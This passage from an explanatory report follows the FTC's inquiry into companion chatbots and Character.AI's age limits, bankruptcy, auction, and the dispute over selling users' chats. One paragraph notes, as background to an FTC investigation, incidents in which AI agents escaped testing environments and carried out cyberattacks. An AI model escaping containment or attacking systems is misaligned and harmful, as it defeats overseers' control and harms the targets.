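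The FTC would need to know what share of users had said they were adults but were identified as minors by the new system, and how many of them the company then blocked. The order's demands on age checks ran until the company had fully complied, so the agency may have received some of this information.

Other critics doubted the ban would be enough even if it worked. Watwe reports in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, complained that the company had not explained what other entertainment it would offer minors. Kentucky later alleged that one of the replacements, Stories, let minors set up scenes between characters that included explicit relationships and violence. A critic quoted by Fortune objected that the company had not changed the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that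 these features also affect adults.

In October 2026, a year after the announcement and two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny reported that these issues included age checks.

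## How has the inquiry proceeded, and what happened to the company?

The FTC was still receiving the companies' answers in June 2026, when chairman Andrew Ferguson said he expected to publish a report in 2027. Character Technologies may no longer run Character.AI by then. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 2 December it announced a buyer for the service, subject to court approval.

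### The study so far

Ferguson said on 10 November 2025 that the FTC was beginning to receive responses, according to MLex's *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*. The 45-day deadline had passed two weeks earlier for any company that received its order on the day of the announcement. The federal government had been shut down since 1 October, and the FTC had invited companies to discuss timing, so either could explain any delay. Ferguson's remark doesn't show whether Character.AI had sent anything.

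In a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), he said that data was arriving, the companies were cooperating, and he expected to release the report "sometime next year". The FTC usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study. Publication in 2027 would be faster, at 16 to 27 months after the orders.

Ferguson said the FTC had chosen the companies selectively because "we didn't want this thing to last forever". He worried that the industry would have changed by the time the FTC published its report. Since the FTC sent its order, Character.AI has already barred minors from open-ended chat, changed its chief executive and put the service up for sale. Much of what the FTC writes about the company's treatment of teenagers will therefore describe past practices.

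In the interview, Ferguson spoke about the cooperation of the companies as a group, so his remark is only weak evidence that Character.AI kept its promise to collaborate. He might not have spoken so generally if one company had been refusing to answer, but he also had reason to keep any dispute out of the press.

He hoped the findings would help Congress and state legislators, who he said were relying mainly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. Many legislators are acting before the findings are out. By June, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots deal with minors, MLex reported. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed a bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots, though its members expected final passage to be difficult.

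### What Ferguson said about enforcement

Ferguson told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He wanted the FTC to understand how chatbots work, then establish what consumers expect of them, before bringing cases under existing law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. He also said the companies' answers would help the agency judge whether their product claims were false. Ferguson plainly expects the study to inform later cases, though it may have no specific law enforcement purpose.

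This matters for Character.AI because FTC staff could compare its public claims of "substantive safety features" with what it told them under oath about tests and complaints.

The FTC's recent AI cases suggest that Ferguson would favor a lawsuit over a company's claims about its product. The agency settled with Workado, which had allegedly made false claims about its detector of AI-written text, and finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised the "world's first robot lawyer". The DoNotPay case is the closest parallel to Character.AI's therapist characters, but DoNotPay made the claim itself, while users wrote many of Character.AI's characters and Character.AI added warnings.

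In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to generate fake reviews. The agency decided that its complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation. Under Ferguson, it therefore seems more likely to sue a chatbot company over what the company told customers than over what people might do with its product. But Ferguson praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, so he seems content for states to move first.

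On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened that investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The background included incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. OpenAI is involved in both inquiries, but Anthropic received none of the 2025 orders. The newer inquiry is an enforcement investigation, separate from the 6(b) study, so it is no sign that the study had become a case against Character.AI.

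### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which it posted on the day it filed. It hoped to find a buyer that would keep the service running and said it would otherwise wind the service down. In a court application the next day, it cited its high costs first and added "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", Bot Mutiny reported. "Regulatory engagement" could include the FTC's order, the state investigations and Kentucky's lawsuit.

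The company's accounts give a better idea of which problem was largest. Colin Adams, the chief executive, set them out in a declaration to the court. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny summarized the figures. The 2026 costs below are monthly averages for January to August.

| Item | Amount per month |
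|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In all three years, computing alone cost more than the company had earned in its best month. The company had reduced this cost by renting cheaper processors and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. It had also added in-app purchases to its advertising and subscriptions. According to Koebler, the company told the court that its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

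The figures support that account. Computing and staff cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had stayed at its record, the August loss would imply that all other costs, including legal bills, were less than $5 million a month. This estimate is rough because it compares an eight-month average with a single month's loss, but legal bills were probably well below the cost of computing.

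The company may also have lost users because of regulatory pressure. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office put its monthly users at 12 million in October 2026. The company had counted 20 million in August 2025. Only about 10% of users had said they were minors, so the ban on open-ended chat cannot explain most of the fall unless many more teenagers had registered as adults. Age checks may also have driven away some adults, and others may have preferred a competitor.

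### Who is buying it

Character.AI entered bankruptcy with a $20 million offer from Disney for a permanent, non-exclusive license to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. The two companies had already signed a services agreement on 18 September, as Character.AI disclosed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney did not offer to run the app, but it has said it will hire most of the staff.

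The company then needed a buyer for the app, the brand and the user accounts. On 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered the day before, to make the opening bid. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs would pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive $350,000.

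Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its final bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for the original $20 million. The two bids total a little over $52 million, compared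 with the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023.

The court is to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs withdraws, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform instead.

### The fight over users' chats

Forty state attorneys general objected almost at once in a notice filed with the court on 14 October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a future owner could reverse them. Character.AI had defended itself by saying that its ban on open-ended chat went much further than the law required, but a buyer could drop any part of a policy that the law does not require. A buyer would have less freedom in the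 states that have since passed chatbot rules.

The coalition set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract the company filed on 5 November included none of them. Under the draft, investigations by attorneys general did not count as a serious problem with the business. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the rules for the sale, but he could still impose privacy conditions when he approves a buyer.

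In late October, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on what data the company could sell and on what terms. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot's assurance that nothing from a conversation would be shared without the user's permission, Smalley reported. It named Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, according to Jones. Oregon's attorney general took credit for securing the review, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, which Nguyen (2026) wrote for the state's justice department.

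By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it asked the court to reject the terms of the opening bid. The proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, users' IP addresses, and the risk scores the company had given to people it flagged. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the states quoted the policy to the court: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

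After the auction, the company replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said chat histories would move to Smirks and Pangs so that people could keep using their accounts, but under-18 accounts and their data would not be transferred.

That meets much of the states' main demand, but it depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors, and the states have argued that it had no adequate way to check. Hong reported that the states wanted to protect conversations "created when they were minors", whatever the user's age now. The company did not say how it would treat chats written at 15 by someone who has since turned 18.

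The buyer will also get the AI models, which the company trained partly on users' conversations. Jones argued that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. The states cited earlier cases in which the FTC had gone further. In 2022 it required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built on personal information they had collected from children under 13. It had imposed a similar requirement on Everalbum, a photo app company, over biometric data.

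### What the bankruptcy means for the study

Chapter 11 probably does not release Character Technologies from its duty to answer the FTC. Bankruptcy law halts most lawsuits and debt collection against a company, but it generally exempts government agencies using their regulatory powers. This will matter little if the company had already filed its full report by October 2026, a year after the original deadline.

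Follow-up questions are a bigger problem because the sale would send the platform to one buyer and most of the staff to another. The company keeps its records while it remains in Chapter 11, but few people might be left at Character Technologies who could explain why it had rejected a safeguard in 2023. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the opening bid required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer.

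The company is also trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer may argue that it doesn't have to answer the FTC on the previous owner's behalf. The FTC could send the buyer a separate order, but that would take time, and Ferguson wants to finish the inquiry quickly.

The accounts left out of the sale matter most to the FTC because they belong to the users it set out to study. Character.AI did not say in its auction announcement whether it would keep or delete them. Deleting them would protect teenagers' privacy but could prevent the FTC from checking the company's figures on minors against the original records.

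The FTC has intervened in a bankruptcy over user data before. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, Ferguson wrote to the Justice Department's bankruptcy officials that any buyer should honor 23andMe's privacy promises. In Character.AI's case, the reported challenges came from the states and the Justice Department. The FTC may have raised concerns privately. It had grounds to, because it enforces the federal law that bars companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's permission. Character.AI's published deadline for most objections to the sale was 18 November.
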